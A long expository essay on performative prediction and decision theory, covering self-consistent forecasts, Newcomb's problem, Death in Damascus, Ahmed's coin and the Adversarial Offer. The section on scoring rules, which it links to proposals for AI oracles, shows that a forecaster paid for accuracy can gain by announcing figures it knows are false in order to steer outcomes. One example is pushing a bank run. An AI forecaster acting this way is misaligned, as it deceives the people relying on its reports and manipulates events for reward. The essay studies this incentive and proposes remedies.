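A forecast f is self-consistent when r(f) = f, which is where the graph of r meets the diagonal of the unit square. At f = 0 the graph is on or above the diagonal, because r(0) is at least 0. At f = 1 it is on or below the diagonal, because r(1) is at most 1. If r is continuous, the intermediate value theorem applied to r(f) − f shows that the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere.

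With more than two possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the drawing. It states that any continuous rule that takes in such a list and returns one of the same length leaves at least one list unchanged. There is exactly one fixed point if any change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the response, for example if a change of 0.1 in the forecast never changes the response by more than 0.06.

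In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible, because people react to a published forecast and can make it false. Two replies appeared in 1954. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published forecast may attract voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, credits both replies with using fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it, though neither showed how to find such a forecast.

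The result has limits. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed only that a correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had already found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

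Continuity is also a stronger assumption for one agent than for an electorate. A slightly higher forecast may change the minds of a few voters in a million. But if a single agent has a firm intention for each f she might hear, r(f) is always 0 or 1, so r is continuous only if she makes the same choice whatever she hears.

### Responses that jump

Suppose the agent one-boxes if the announced f is at most 0.5 and two-boxes if it is higher. Every announcement is then wrong, because her probability of one-boxing drops from 1 to 0 as f passes 0.5 and never equals f. If this agent can play, the rules must specify what the predictor does when no announcement would be correct.

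Allowing the agent a set of responses at each f, instead of just one, restores a self-consistent forecast under the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. If the agent may one-box with any probability from 0 to 1 at f = 0.5, the graph has a vertical line at the jump, which crosses the diagonal at a height of 0.5. The theorem requires the permitted responses at each f to form an unbroken interval and the graph to include its own limit points.

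The agent still has to mix in exactly the right proportion. If she is indifferent between the acts at f = 0.5, she has no reason to avoid that mix, but no reason to choose it either. If she is determined to one-box at 0.5, the theorem does not describe her.

If the agent's response is continuous but steep, a small error in the announced probability can make the forecast badly wrong. Suppose the probability of one-boxing falls linearly from 1 to 0 as f rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The self-consistent forecast is again 0.5. But if the predictor announces 0.505, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.25, so an error of half a percentage point makes the forecast wrong by more than 25 points.

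Perdomo keeps the jump and randomises the announcement. In his example, an event has probability f + 0.01 if the forecast f is at most 0.5, and f − 0.01 if it is higher, so every announcement is wrong by one percentage point. If the forecaster announces 0.5 half of the time and 0.502 the other half, the average forecast is 0.501, and the average probability of the event is (0.51 + 0.492)/2 = 0.501. Someone could still find the errors by tallying the two announcements separately, but not by grouping nearby forecasts together. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn such a randomised forecast from experience, however irregular the response, and that it will pass any finite list of tests that vary continuously with the forecast.

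A forecast can pass the tests and still be uninformative. In the example, we learn little more from it than that the event is as likely as not, and its average squared error is about 0.25. If the forecaster had announced 0, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01.

### A lottery over definite predictions

A predictor that must name an act can choose it at random, but this achieves much less than a self-consistent forecast does. A rebel always does the opposite of what she hears. If the predictor tosses a fair coin to decide which act to announce, she one-boxes half the time. Her acts then have the same distribution as the predictions, but every prediction is false.

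Such a lottery exists for every agent. Let a be the probability that she one-boxes after hearing "one-boxing", and b the probability that she one-boxes after hearing "two-boxing". If the predictor announces one-boxing with probability s, she one-boxes with probability sa + (1 − s)b. This equals s when

s = b/(1 − a + b).

If a = 1 and b = 0, she does whatever she hears predicted, so every value of s works. For an agent with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, the formula gives s = 0.6, and she one-boxes 60% of the time. But the prediction she hears comes true with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28.

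Matching the overall distribution is therefore a weaker requirement than calibration, which compares each forecast with the acts of the agents who heard it. Rebels fail the calibration test because none of those who hear "one-boxing" take one box. Their behaviour also doesn't determine what a rebel would do if the predictor announced only the odds of its lottery, and not the result. If she would toss a fair coin to choose on hearing f = 0.5, then 0.5 is a self-consistent forecast.

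### Filling the box with probability f

Now let the predictor announce f and fill the opaque box by a separate lottery with chance f. As before, EDT agrees with CDT that an agent who knows f should take both boxes, which makes r(f) = 0 throughout. The only self-consistent forecast is f = 0, so the box is empty and followers of both theories leave with $1,000. (For EDT, this assumes that the agent allows some chance of a mistaken announcement, as it did with transparent boxes.)

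An FDT agent compares policies. A policy whose self-consistent forecast is f earns

f × M + (1 − f) × K,

the same sum as under the matching rule, and it is highest at f = 1. She therefore wants f = 1 to be a fixed point and wants there to be no others. One-boxing whatever she hears achieves this and earns $1,000,000. So does the policy r(f) = (1 + f)/2, under which she would one-box only half of the time on hearing f = 0. A predictor that must be right can announce only f = 1 to either agent, and their responses to other values matter only because they make those values false.

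If she one-boxes on hearing f = 1 and two-boxes on hearing anything else, both f = 1 and f = 0 are self-consistent. She is then like the conformist with transparent boxes, and the predictor can leave her with either $1,000,000 or $1,000.

### Who chooses among several fixed points?

Requiring the forecast to be right does not determine the outcome when several forecasts would be. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability f of a run on a bank. Its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

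r(f) = f − 1.5 × (f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9).

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, so the newspaper could honestly publish whichever is best for the bank.

If the newspaper does not deliberately choose a fixed point, its initial forecast may determine which one it reaches. Suppose it keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the last forecast produced. Starting from 0.5, it moves to 0.476 and then towards 0.1, while from 0.7 it moves to 0.718 and then towards 0.9. Forecasts near the middle fixed point, 0.6, move away from it, so the newspaper will settle there only if it starts at exactly 0.6.

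In fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), the agent herself chooses which belief to hold. Abram Demski has set out the theory and credits much of it to Scott Garrabrant. The agent starts with a map from each belief she could adopt to the probabilities that would be true if she adopted it. She must adopt a belief that the map leaves unchanged, and if there are several, she picks the one with the highest expected utility. For example, a patient may know that a pill is a placebo and that it will work if and only if she believes it will. Either belief would be correct, so under FixDT she should believe that it will work.

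The philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed cases of this kind in 2013, though she asked what it is rational to believe on purely epistemic grounds. In one, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his degree of belief that he will succeed. Every degree of belief c is then self-consistent, with an expected squared error of c(1 − c). This error is zero if he is certain that he will get across or certain that he will fall, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one certainty to the other. FixDT breaks the tie in favour of getting across.

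Another of Greaves's cases resembles Newcomb's problem. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague is very good at predicting what Charlie believes, and the more strongly he expects her to think him guilty, the more likely he is to have scrambled files that she has now read. If Charlie could believe him innocent, she would be wrong about that but could expect to be right about much of what is in the files. FixDT rules out this belief. Her evidence of guilt is conclusive whatever she believes, so believing him innocent is not a fixed point, even if it would make her other beliefs more accurate.

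FixDT also treats actions as self-fulfilling beliefs. For example, a robot's motor might be wired to run with whatever probability the robot assigns to its running, so the robot turns the motor on by expecting it to run. If the agent in the announced version of Newcomb's problem works like this, r(f) = f and every forecast is self-consistent. FixDT then selects f = 1, and she one-boxes. But if she hears f and then decides by CDT, r(f) is 0 for every f, so f = 0 is the only fixed point FixDT can select. An FDT agent chooses the response function itself, whereas FixDT takes the function as given and chooses among its fixed points.

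The agent also has to learn the function, and here Demski is pessimistic. Suppose that her act does follow her belief, but she gives a probability of 1% to a rival hypothesis on which she one-boxes only half as often as she expects to. Her overall estimate of r(f) is

0.99 × f + 0.01 × f/2 = 0.995 × f,

and its only fixed point is f = 0. She therefore expects to two-box, and does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so her experience never counts against the false one. Demski thinks that agents can probably learn fixed points that attract nearby beliefs, as 0.1 and 0.9 do in the bank example. Those may be the worst ones available.

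### Would a predictor paid for accuracy be self-consistent?

So far the rules have required the predictor to be right. In practice, someone might instead reward it for accuracy and hope that self-consistency follows. The usual method is a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster maximises her expected reward only by reporting her actual probability. One example is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where one-boxing counts as 1 and two-boxing as 0.

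Proper scoring rules work when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. When it can, they may reward a forecaster for manipulating the outcome, as Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. Oesterheld and colleagues then studied how far the forecast that a scoring rule rewards can be from a self-consistent one. They were interested in proposals to use AI systems as oracles, which only answer questions, but their results apply to any forecaster.

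Suppose that the agent's response is r(f) = 0.9 − 0.6f. Setting r(f) = f gives 1.6f = 0.9, so the self-consistent forecast is 0.5625. The expected squared error of any announcement f has two parts:

(r(f) − f)² + r(f) × (1 − r(f)).

The first part measures how wrong the announcement is. The second is the variance of the act, which measures how hard the act is to predict even for someone who knows its probability. For this response function the sum is

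0.9 − 2.4f + 2.2f²,

which is lowest at f = 2.4/4.4 = 0.545.

| | Announced f | True rate r(f) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent forecast | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.2461 |
| Best-scoring forecast | 0.545 | 0.573 | 0.2455 |

The predictor gains by announcing a number it knows is too low. This makes the agent a little more likely to one-box, which moves her further from 50% and makes her easier to predict. For a tiny move away from the fixed point, this gain is proportional to the move, while the penalty for being wrong is proportional to its square. Some dishonesty therefore benefits the predictor here unless r is flat at the fixed point or the fixed point is exactly 0.5, because in those cases a tiny move brings no gain proportional to its size.

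The distortion is less than three percentage points in this example, but it can be much larger. Suppose r(f) = 0.24 + 0.5f, so that a higher forecast f makes the agent more likely to one-box. The self-consistent forecast is 0.48. The expected squared error simplifies to 0.24 + 0.02f, which is lowest at f = 0. The predictor therefore announces a zero probability of one-boxing, although it knows that the agent will then one-box with probability 0.24.

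Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some response function has only that fixed point, yet a different forecast gets a higher expected score. The proof starts with r(f) = f, where every forecast is self-consistent. There, a strictly proper rule gives some more extreme forecast a higher expected score than the chosen fixed point. Tilting the response function very slightly can leave only the chosen point fixed while barely changing the expected scores, so the extreme forecast still scores higher. They also show that for a smooth response function drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

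They also bound the error. For squared error and two outcomes, if the slope of r is never steeper than L in either direction, the best-scoring announcement satisfies

|r(f) − f| ≤ L × |f − 1/2|.

The response 0.9 − 0.6f reaches this limit exactly, since 0.6 × 0.0455 = 0.0273. Because f is at most 1/2 away from 1/2, the error can never exceed L/2. When L is below 1, the announcement also lies within |r(f) − f|/(1 − L) of the fixed point. As L approaches 1, this bound becomes useless, and the best-scoring forecast can be near 0 and almost accurate even though the only fixed point is near 1.

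Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 random linear response functions. They treated each forecast as a point in space and found that the best-scoring forecast was, on average, 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point. These were toy models, and nobody knows how closely real responses resemble them.

When there are several fixed points, the score also affects which of them the forecaster aims for. In the bank example, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected squared error of 0.09. If the newspaper instead announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run is 0.946 and the expected squared error is only 0.054. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore make a run very likely, even though an honest forecast of 0.1 would have kept the probability at 0.1.

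In the announced version of Newcomb's problem, this difficulty arises only with agents whose choice depends on the announced f. The predictor cannot influence agents who two-box at every f or one-box at every f, so it scores best by announcing the true probability.

### Better incentives

With only two outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes, if one knows how steep r can be. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. They admit that this is impractical because it might pay millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, but they prove that any rule with the same guarantee must have stakes that vary this way. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given steepness.

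Another approach is to keep the forecaster from choosing forecasts for their influence on the outcome. Suppose that the predictor announces a forecast, observes how often agents one-box, and announces that frequency next time, as if the forecast had no effect. With r(f) = 0.9 − 0.6f and a first forecast of 0.5, it next announces 0.6, 0.54, 0.576 and 0.554, and its forecasts approach 0.5625. The predictor reaches a fixed point this way without selecting among the possible ones. If the response were steeper than the diagonal, the forecasts could overshoot further each time, and the predictor would have to adjust them in smaller steps. A prediction market can have a similar effect if each trader is too small to move the price much, because each then gains most by correcting it.

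*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes forecasting what will happen given each possible reaction to the forecast. In a simplified example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections is above 1/2, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, but the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. This works because the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. Newcomb's predictor has no such intermediate step, because the agent's reaction to the forecast is the act it has to predict.

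Even with conditional forecasts, a forecaster can still have a reason to lie. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%, and the forecaster's penalty is its squared error. If it reports both chances truthfully, the decision-maker picks the first action and the expected penalty is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the first action, the decision-maker picks the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The lie goes undetected because nobody tries the first action. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems in general. They mention a remedy by Rubi Hudson, also from 2025, in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

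Their own most general remedy is to fine the forecaster only for being wrong and not for the unpredictability of the outcome. In the expression for expected squared error, this means keeping (r(f) − f)² and dropping the variance. Nobody can observe r(f) directly, but if n agents hear the same forecast and a share s of them one-box, then

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

equals (r(f) − f)² on average. For the response 0.9 − 0.6f, the expected fine is zero at 0.5625 and 0.0007 at 0.545, so the predictor now does best by announcing the self-consistent forecast. The formula needs at least two agents who hear the same f and respond to it in the same way, so it cannot set the predictor's pay for a single game.

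## Death in Damascus: when every definite prediction defeats itself

In the announced version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to find a forecast that is still right after the agent reacts to it. An agent who tries to predict her own choice can have the same difficulty, even if nobody announces a forecast to her. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the standard example in 1978. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo, and she dies if she and Death are in the same city. Death has already written the city he will visit in his appointment book, based on a very reliable prediction of where she will be, and he cannot change the entry.

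Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and let q be her probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Her choice does not affect the book, so a causal theorist values staying at 100q and leaving at 100(1 − q). If she settles on staying, she must conclude that Death foresaw it, so q falls to nearly 0 and leaving looks better by almost 100. If she settles on leaving, q rises to nearly 1 and staying looks better. In Newcomb's problem, her opinion about the box also changes as she makes up her mind, but two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever that opinion is. Here, the option CDT recommends depends on q, which changes with what she expects to do.

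Neither act is ratifiable, because neither still looks best once she is sure she will choose it. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) recounts that Gibbard and Harper considered this an oddity of the case and not a fault in CDT, but replies that this is little help to someone who has to choose. An evidential theorist avoids the problem. She expects to die in either city, so she is indifferent between them. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) points out that she stays if the journey has any drawback.

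### Deliberating towards an equilibrium

Brian Skyrms proposed in 1990 that an agent deliberates gradually. She starts with a probability for each act and calculates the acts' expected utilities. She then becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose the better act, adjusts her opinion about where Death will be to match, and repeats the calculation. In Khan's statement of the model, the probability of an act rises at a rate proportional to its advantage over the alternative. Deliberation ends when she is certain which act she will choose or when the two acts have equal expected utility.

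*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a version in which life is worth $1,000, the journey to Aleppo costs $1 and Death is never wrong. An agent who is 90% sure she will stay values staying at $100 and leaving at $899. But she also believes that she will choose the act with the higher expected utility, so she should be less sure of staying. As she becomes more confident that she will leave, she also expects more strongly that Death will be in Aleppo, and the expected value of leaving falls. She stops adjusting when her probability of staying is 50.05%, where each act is worth $499.50. This belief is a fixed point, like a self-consistent forecast, except that the agent is forecasting herself.

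Causal theorists disagree about what she should do next. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. According to Plommer, Arntzenius hoped to satisfy this maxim with a mixed act that has the equilibrium probabilities, although Arntzenius also thinks that decision theory tells us only what to believe about our acts. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, rejects the maxim and argues that an agent may choose an act she knows she will regret, provided it has the highest causal expected utility given all her evidence about what her acts would cause. At the equilibrium, this permits either city. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, explains that William Harper, writing in 1986, permitted only the mixed act with the equilibrium probabilities.

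Soares and Levinstein give a reason based on calibration for expecting the agent to mix in this way. If she often faces such choices and always gives herself a 50.05% chance of staying, she should in fact stay about half the time. If she stayed 90% of the time, she would be ignoring evidence about herself.

### A stable belief that is not the best policy

Suppose that Death cannot foresee the agent's act but knows her probabilities of going to each city, and picks his own city at random with the same probabilities, as under the matching rule. Surviving is worth 100 in Damascus and 80 in Aleppo, and dying is worth 0 in either. Let a be the probability that she goes to Aleppo, which is also the probability that Death does.

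A causal theorist is in equilibrium when the two cities look equally good:

100a = 80(1 − a), so a = 4/9.

At a = 4/9, each city is worth 44.4. Suppose she starts at a = 0.2, where Damascus looks worth 20 and Aleppo 64. If at each step she raises a by 0.002 for every unit of Aleppo's advantage, a rises to 0.288, 0.344 and 0.380, and gradually approaches 4/9.

To find the best policy, we need the chance that she and Death end up in different cities. She survives in Damascus with probability (1 − a)a and in Aleppo with probability a(1 − a), so her expected payoff is

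100(1 − a)a + 80a(1 − a) = 180a(1 − a).

This is highest at a = 1/2, where it is 45. At a = 4/9 it is 44.4.

Death's forecast is calibrated in both cases because his probability for Aleppo always equals hers. Calibration therefore does not determine which value of a she should choose.

The two answers differ because a change in a has two effects, and CDT counts only one of them. Let f be the probability that Death draws Aleppo. The agent's expected payoff is

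100(1 − a)f + 80a(1 − f).

If a rises and f stays the same, the payoff changes at the rate 80(1 − f) − 100f, which is zero at f = 4/9. This is the effect a causal theorist considers. But f rises with a, and the payoff changes with f at the rate 100(1 − a) − 80a, which is 20 at a = 4/9. The agent gains if Death goes to Aleppo more often, because she is usually in Damascus and survival is worth more there. Near the equilibrium, each percentage point she adds to a therefore raises her payoff by about 0.2.

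At a = 1/2, the two effects are −10 and +10, so they cancel. A causal theorist counts only the −10. She values Damascus at 50 and Aleppo at 40, so she would rather go to Damascus for certain. But if she were the kind of agent who did that, a would be 0 and Death would be waiting there. Joyce permits an agent who reaches the equilibrium to pick either city, but if she always picks Damascus, Death will be waiting for her too. She earns 44.4 only if she goes to Aleppo four times in nine.

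An FDT agent chooses a = 1/2 and keeps to it. An evidential theorist does the same if she chooses the value of a and a device then carries out her choice. If she can reconsider once she is sure that a is 1/2, her act gives her no evidence about a separate lottery, so she too prefers Damascus.

CDT can also endorse a = 1/2 if Death picks his city by running one conscious simulation of the agent, and she thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. If she is real, choosing Aleppo over Damascus gains her 80(1 − a) − 100a in expectation. If she is the simulation, choosing Aleppo sends Death there, which gains the real agent 100(1 − a) − 80a. The average of these gains is 90 − 180a, which is zero only when a = 1/2.

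### Paying for a coin

Suppose Death once again foresees the act itself, and survival is worth 100 in either city. In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who sells the agent a fair coin that will choose the city for her. Death can foresee whether she buys the coin but not how it lands. Suppose the coin costs 1.

An evidential theorist expects 0 from choosing either city herself. If she buys the coin, she survives half the time, so she expects 50 − 1 = 49. She would pay any price below 50 for it.

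A causal theorist never buys the coin, whatever she believes about where Death will be. She values the cities at 100q and 100(1 − q), which add up to 100, so at least one of them is always worth 50 or more. The coin takes her to Death's city half of the time whatever q is, so it is always worth 49 after its price. Yet if Death always predicts refusers' choices correctly, everyone who refuses the coin dies, and about half of the buyers survive. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even a committed causal theorist would refuse it.

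A causal theorist can make the familiar reply that every buyer who survives would have been better off by 1 if she had gone to the same city without paying. But the theorist cannot defend refusing the coin as she defends two-boxing, by naming an option that does better wherever Death is. Going to Damascus is better than buying the coin if Death is in Aleppo, but much worse if he is in Damascus.

### Can she randomise for free?

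Only an equally unpredictable toss that costs nothing beats the coin in every case. Lu thinks the agent may have one. The only equilibrium gives each city a probability of 1/2 and paying for the coin a probability of 0. If the agent can then act as a chance device herself, as Harper supposed, she has no reason to pay for another. She could also toss the penny she would have paid for the coin.

This works only if Death cannot foresee the free toss. In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz separates four cases. He supposes that a causal theorist is still undecided after deliberating, and that something other than reasoning then breaks the tie. The table gives average payoffs on the scale used here.

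| What Death can foresee | Causal theorist who stays undecided | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 50 | 49 |
| Only the coin | 50 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 49 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in two of the four cases, but Ahmed's example is the one in which Death foresees only the tie-break. Lu doubts that this case is coherent. Death cannot learn from the agent's past behaviour, since she has never been in this situation. Simulating her reasoning would take him only as far as the equilibrium, and what she does after that seems random even to her.

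But what seems random to her need not be random to Death, just as Newcomb's predictor could foresee a choice based on the digits of her phone number. Death could simulate both the reasoning that led to the tie and whatever breaks it. If he foresees the tie-break with probability R, an agent who relies on it averages 100(1 − R), so the coin is better once R exceeds 0.51, which is just above chance.

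Lu also argues from penalty kicks. A goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face to predict each kick. The kicker has a gadget that randomises her direction at the last moment but leaves a small scar. She should use it, and CDT agrees, because using it affects what the goalkeeper can learn. But if he makes his prediction when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget is useless. Lu thinks Death is like the goalkeeper with closed eyes, and that people want to buy the coin because they confuse Death with the goalkeeper who is still watching.

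The example is less persuasive if we take the 99% seriously. If the goalkeeper is still that accurate with his eyes closed, a hundred kickers who don't use the gadget score about one goal between them, and a hundred who do score about fifty. People who find the gadget useless may doubt that anyone could save so many penalties with his eyes closed. Lu concedes that causal theorists will do badly if the situation is possible and free randomising is not. He blames the situation, and compares it to one in which a demon punishes people for deliberating as causal theorists. But Death finds anyone who picks a city without the coin, whatever theory she follows.

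### What a foreseeable mixture is worth

Plommer identifies a mistake in how several causal theorists value mixed acts. In his example, Tom and Tim are brothers from an animal shelter, and they are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. An even $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But if you must bet on "dog" when Tom is a cat and on "cat" when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose, even though averaging the two fair bets gives an expected loss of zero. The average is wrong because the event that selects your bet also determines whether it wins.

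The same is true of a mixed act whose outcome Death can foresee. The agent is sure that Death will be in whichever city the mixture selects, so if she is certain that she will mix, she should value mixing at 0. An average would give 50, because each city looks worth 50 at the equilibrium. In Plommer's own example, a game-show host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresees the contestant will not open, and box A always contains an extra $10. The contestant never finds the $100, so opening box A with probability 11/20 is worth 11/20 × $10 = $5.50. The usual method gives $55.

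Plommer proves that no mixed act is ratifiable against such predictors. Averaging is correct when the predictor knows only the probabilities, as in the 4/9 example, and also for the merchant's coin, which is worth 49.

Plommer concludes that rational choice cannot require ratifiability, since an agent cannot be obliged to do what is impossible. He tentatively sides with Joyce that the agent may choose either city once her beliefs are in equilibrium. This does not answer Ahmed, because each city still looks better than the coin. Plommer also admits that it is unclear how she could carry out her choice. As she sets off for Aleppo, she should become more confident that she is going there, which gives her a reason to turn back. She must either keep her equilibrium beliefs until it is too late to change course, or go on with a plan that now looks bad to her.

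Schwarz also values the undecided state at 0 when Death can foresee how it ends, but he draws a different conclusion. Any definite choice looks better than remaining undecided, so indecision is not an equilibrium. Being sure of one city is not an equilibrium either, because the other looks better. If she is sure she will buy the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo would save her 1. CDT therefore permits nothing. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd, and asks us to imagine that the price is both her arms. EDT still tells her to pay if she values her arms at less than half her life. But if she is confident that she will pay, she can see that going straight to Aleppo would give her the same even chance of surviving, with her arms intact.

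He suggests that decision theory may give no recommendation here, or that it may need a further rule for choosing among unstable states. If the rule ranks each state by what she expects once she is in it, buying the coin comes first, with 49 against 0. A causal theorist could adopt this rule and survive half of the time. But as Plommer notes, an act has the same causal and evidential expected utility for an agent who is certain she will perform it, so the rule would choose the coin by making the same comparison as EDT.

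### Functional decision theory and the appointment book

An FDT agent takes Death's prediction to depend on the output of her decision procedure. If the procedure returned either city, Death would be there, but if it returned "buy the coin", he could only guess where she would go. She therefore buys the coin, for an expected payoff of 49. When there is no coin and the journey costs $1, she stays in Damascus, since she would die in either city and staying saves the $1.

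EDT gives the same verdicts, but Soares and Levinstein think it reaches them for the wrong reason. They illustrate the difference with a blackmail letter. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will respond by paying him $1,000, or if there are termites and she will not pay. An evidential theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. An FDT agent refuses, because her decision procedure affects in which cases she gets the letter but not whether she has termites, so she would lose $1,000 by paying and gain nothing.

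Soares and Levinstein add a third destination to show that no standard version of CDT can escape the problem. Surviving is worth $1,000 and dying in either city $0. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001, and if she dies there she talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. The climb is worth $500 if Death is on the mountain and −$1 if he is not. Wherever Death is, either city is better than climbing, so CDT never recommends the climb, and the causal theorist dies in a city and gets $0. Followers of EDT and FDT climb and get $500. This gives a convinced two-boxer little reason to change her mind, since she already accepts that an option can be worse in every case and still make the people who choose it richer. Ahmed's coin is harder for her to dismiss because no other option is better than the coin in every case.

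The main objection to FDT is again that subjunctive dependence has no formal definition. In the 2017 paper, Death runs a copy, or near copy, of the agent's procedure. In the 2020 journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares no longer require this. Death may just look the agent up in an appointment book, and if she thinks the book is reliable, its entry depends on her procedure. But they say that a prediction does not depend on a blue-eyed agent's procedure if the predictor goes only by eye colour, knowing that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. Since both methods can be reliable, reliability cannot distinguish them. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT also lacks a theory of when two algorithms are similar enough to vary together, though they argue that the right verdicts are clear in the cases they discuss.

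Levinstein and Soares also show that a case can be fully specified for a causal theorist but not for FDT. In Joyce's Murder Lesion, a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot at a tyrant and certain to miss if they do. FDT is a fixed function, so the lesion cannot change what it returns. They therefore have to stipulate how the lesion and the function share control of the act. In the version they work out, the agent should shoot, but they accept that the answer may differ in other versions.

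Whether an FDT agent should buy Ahmed's coin also depends on how Death makes his prediction. If he simulates her, she should buy it. If he goes by how people with her eye colour usually choose, she should treat his location as fixed. One of the cities then has an expected value of at least 50 for her, so she refuses the coin for the same reason a causal theorist does.

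## Bets offered by a predictor

A causal theorist who refuses Ahmed's coin can say that Death is coming whatever she does, and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that the predictor left them an empty box. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the agent has no such excuse, because the agent can walk away without losing anything. In this case, called the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to take, so both boxes contain money if she expected him to buy nothing. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict.

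An evidential theorist expects any box he takes to hold money with probability 0.25, so buying is worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Buying nothing is worth $0, so he declines. An FDT agent does the same if the prediction depends on his decision procedure, and otherwise reasons like a causal theorist.

A causal theorist buys. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to take B1, B2 or nothing. B1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1,

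(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1.

At least one box therefore holds money with probability 1/2 or more, so its expected content is at least $1.50 and the buyer expects to gain at least $0.50 after paying for it. This is true whatever he believes about the prediction, so resolving to decline does not help. If he is sure he will buy nothing, p₀ is 0.75, and he expects to gain at least $1.62 from buying the box more likely to hold money. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty and that its expected content is only $0.75.

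The causal theorist can say that the other box would have been a better purchase, but that does not justify buying. Each box gains him $2 or loses him $1 depending on the prediction, so neither is better than declining in every case. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that few people will ever face Newcomb's problem, so a causal theorist can dismiss doing badly in it, but here the seller profits and has a reason to seek him out.

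The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability 1/2 + e, she profits by filling the boxes with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e). At 55% accuracy she could use $2.10. The buyer thinks the better box is worth at least $1.05, while the seller pays out 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents, on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller with his source code can predict him perfectly.

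### A sure loss in two steps

The buyer loses money only on average, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about which expectations should guide a choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the case to a Dutch book, a series of choices that together are certain to cost the agent money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and presents the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will accept this offer, and he cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

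A causal theorist pays the $0.20 on Monday because he thinks about Tuesday's purchase as he would think about a stranger's. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25 if he doesn't pay. He loses $0.20 whatever the seller predicted, although he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. A simpler scheme, in which the seller charges a small fee to take the box back, might fail, because a buyer who foresees that he will return the box has no reason to buy it.

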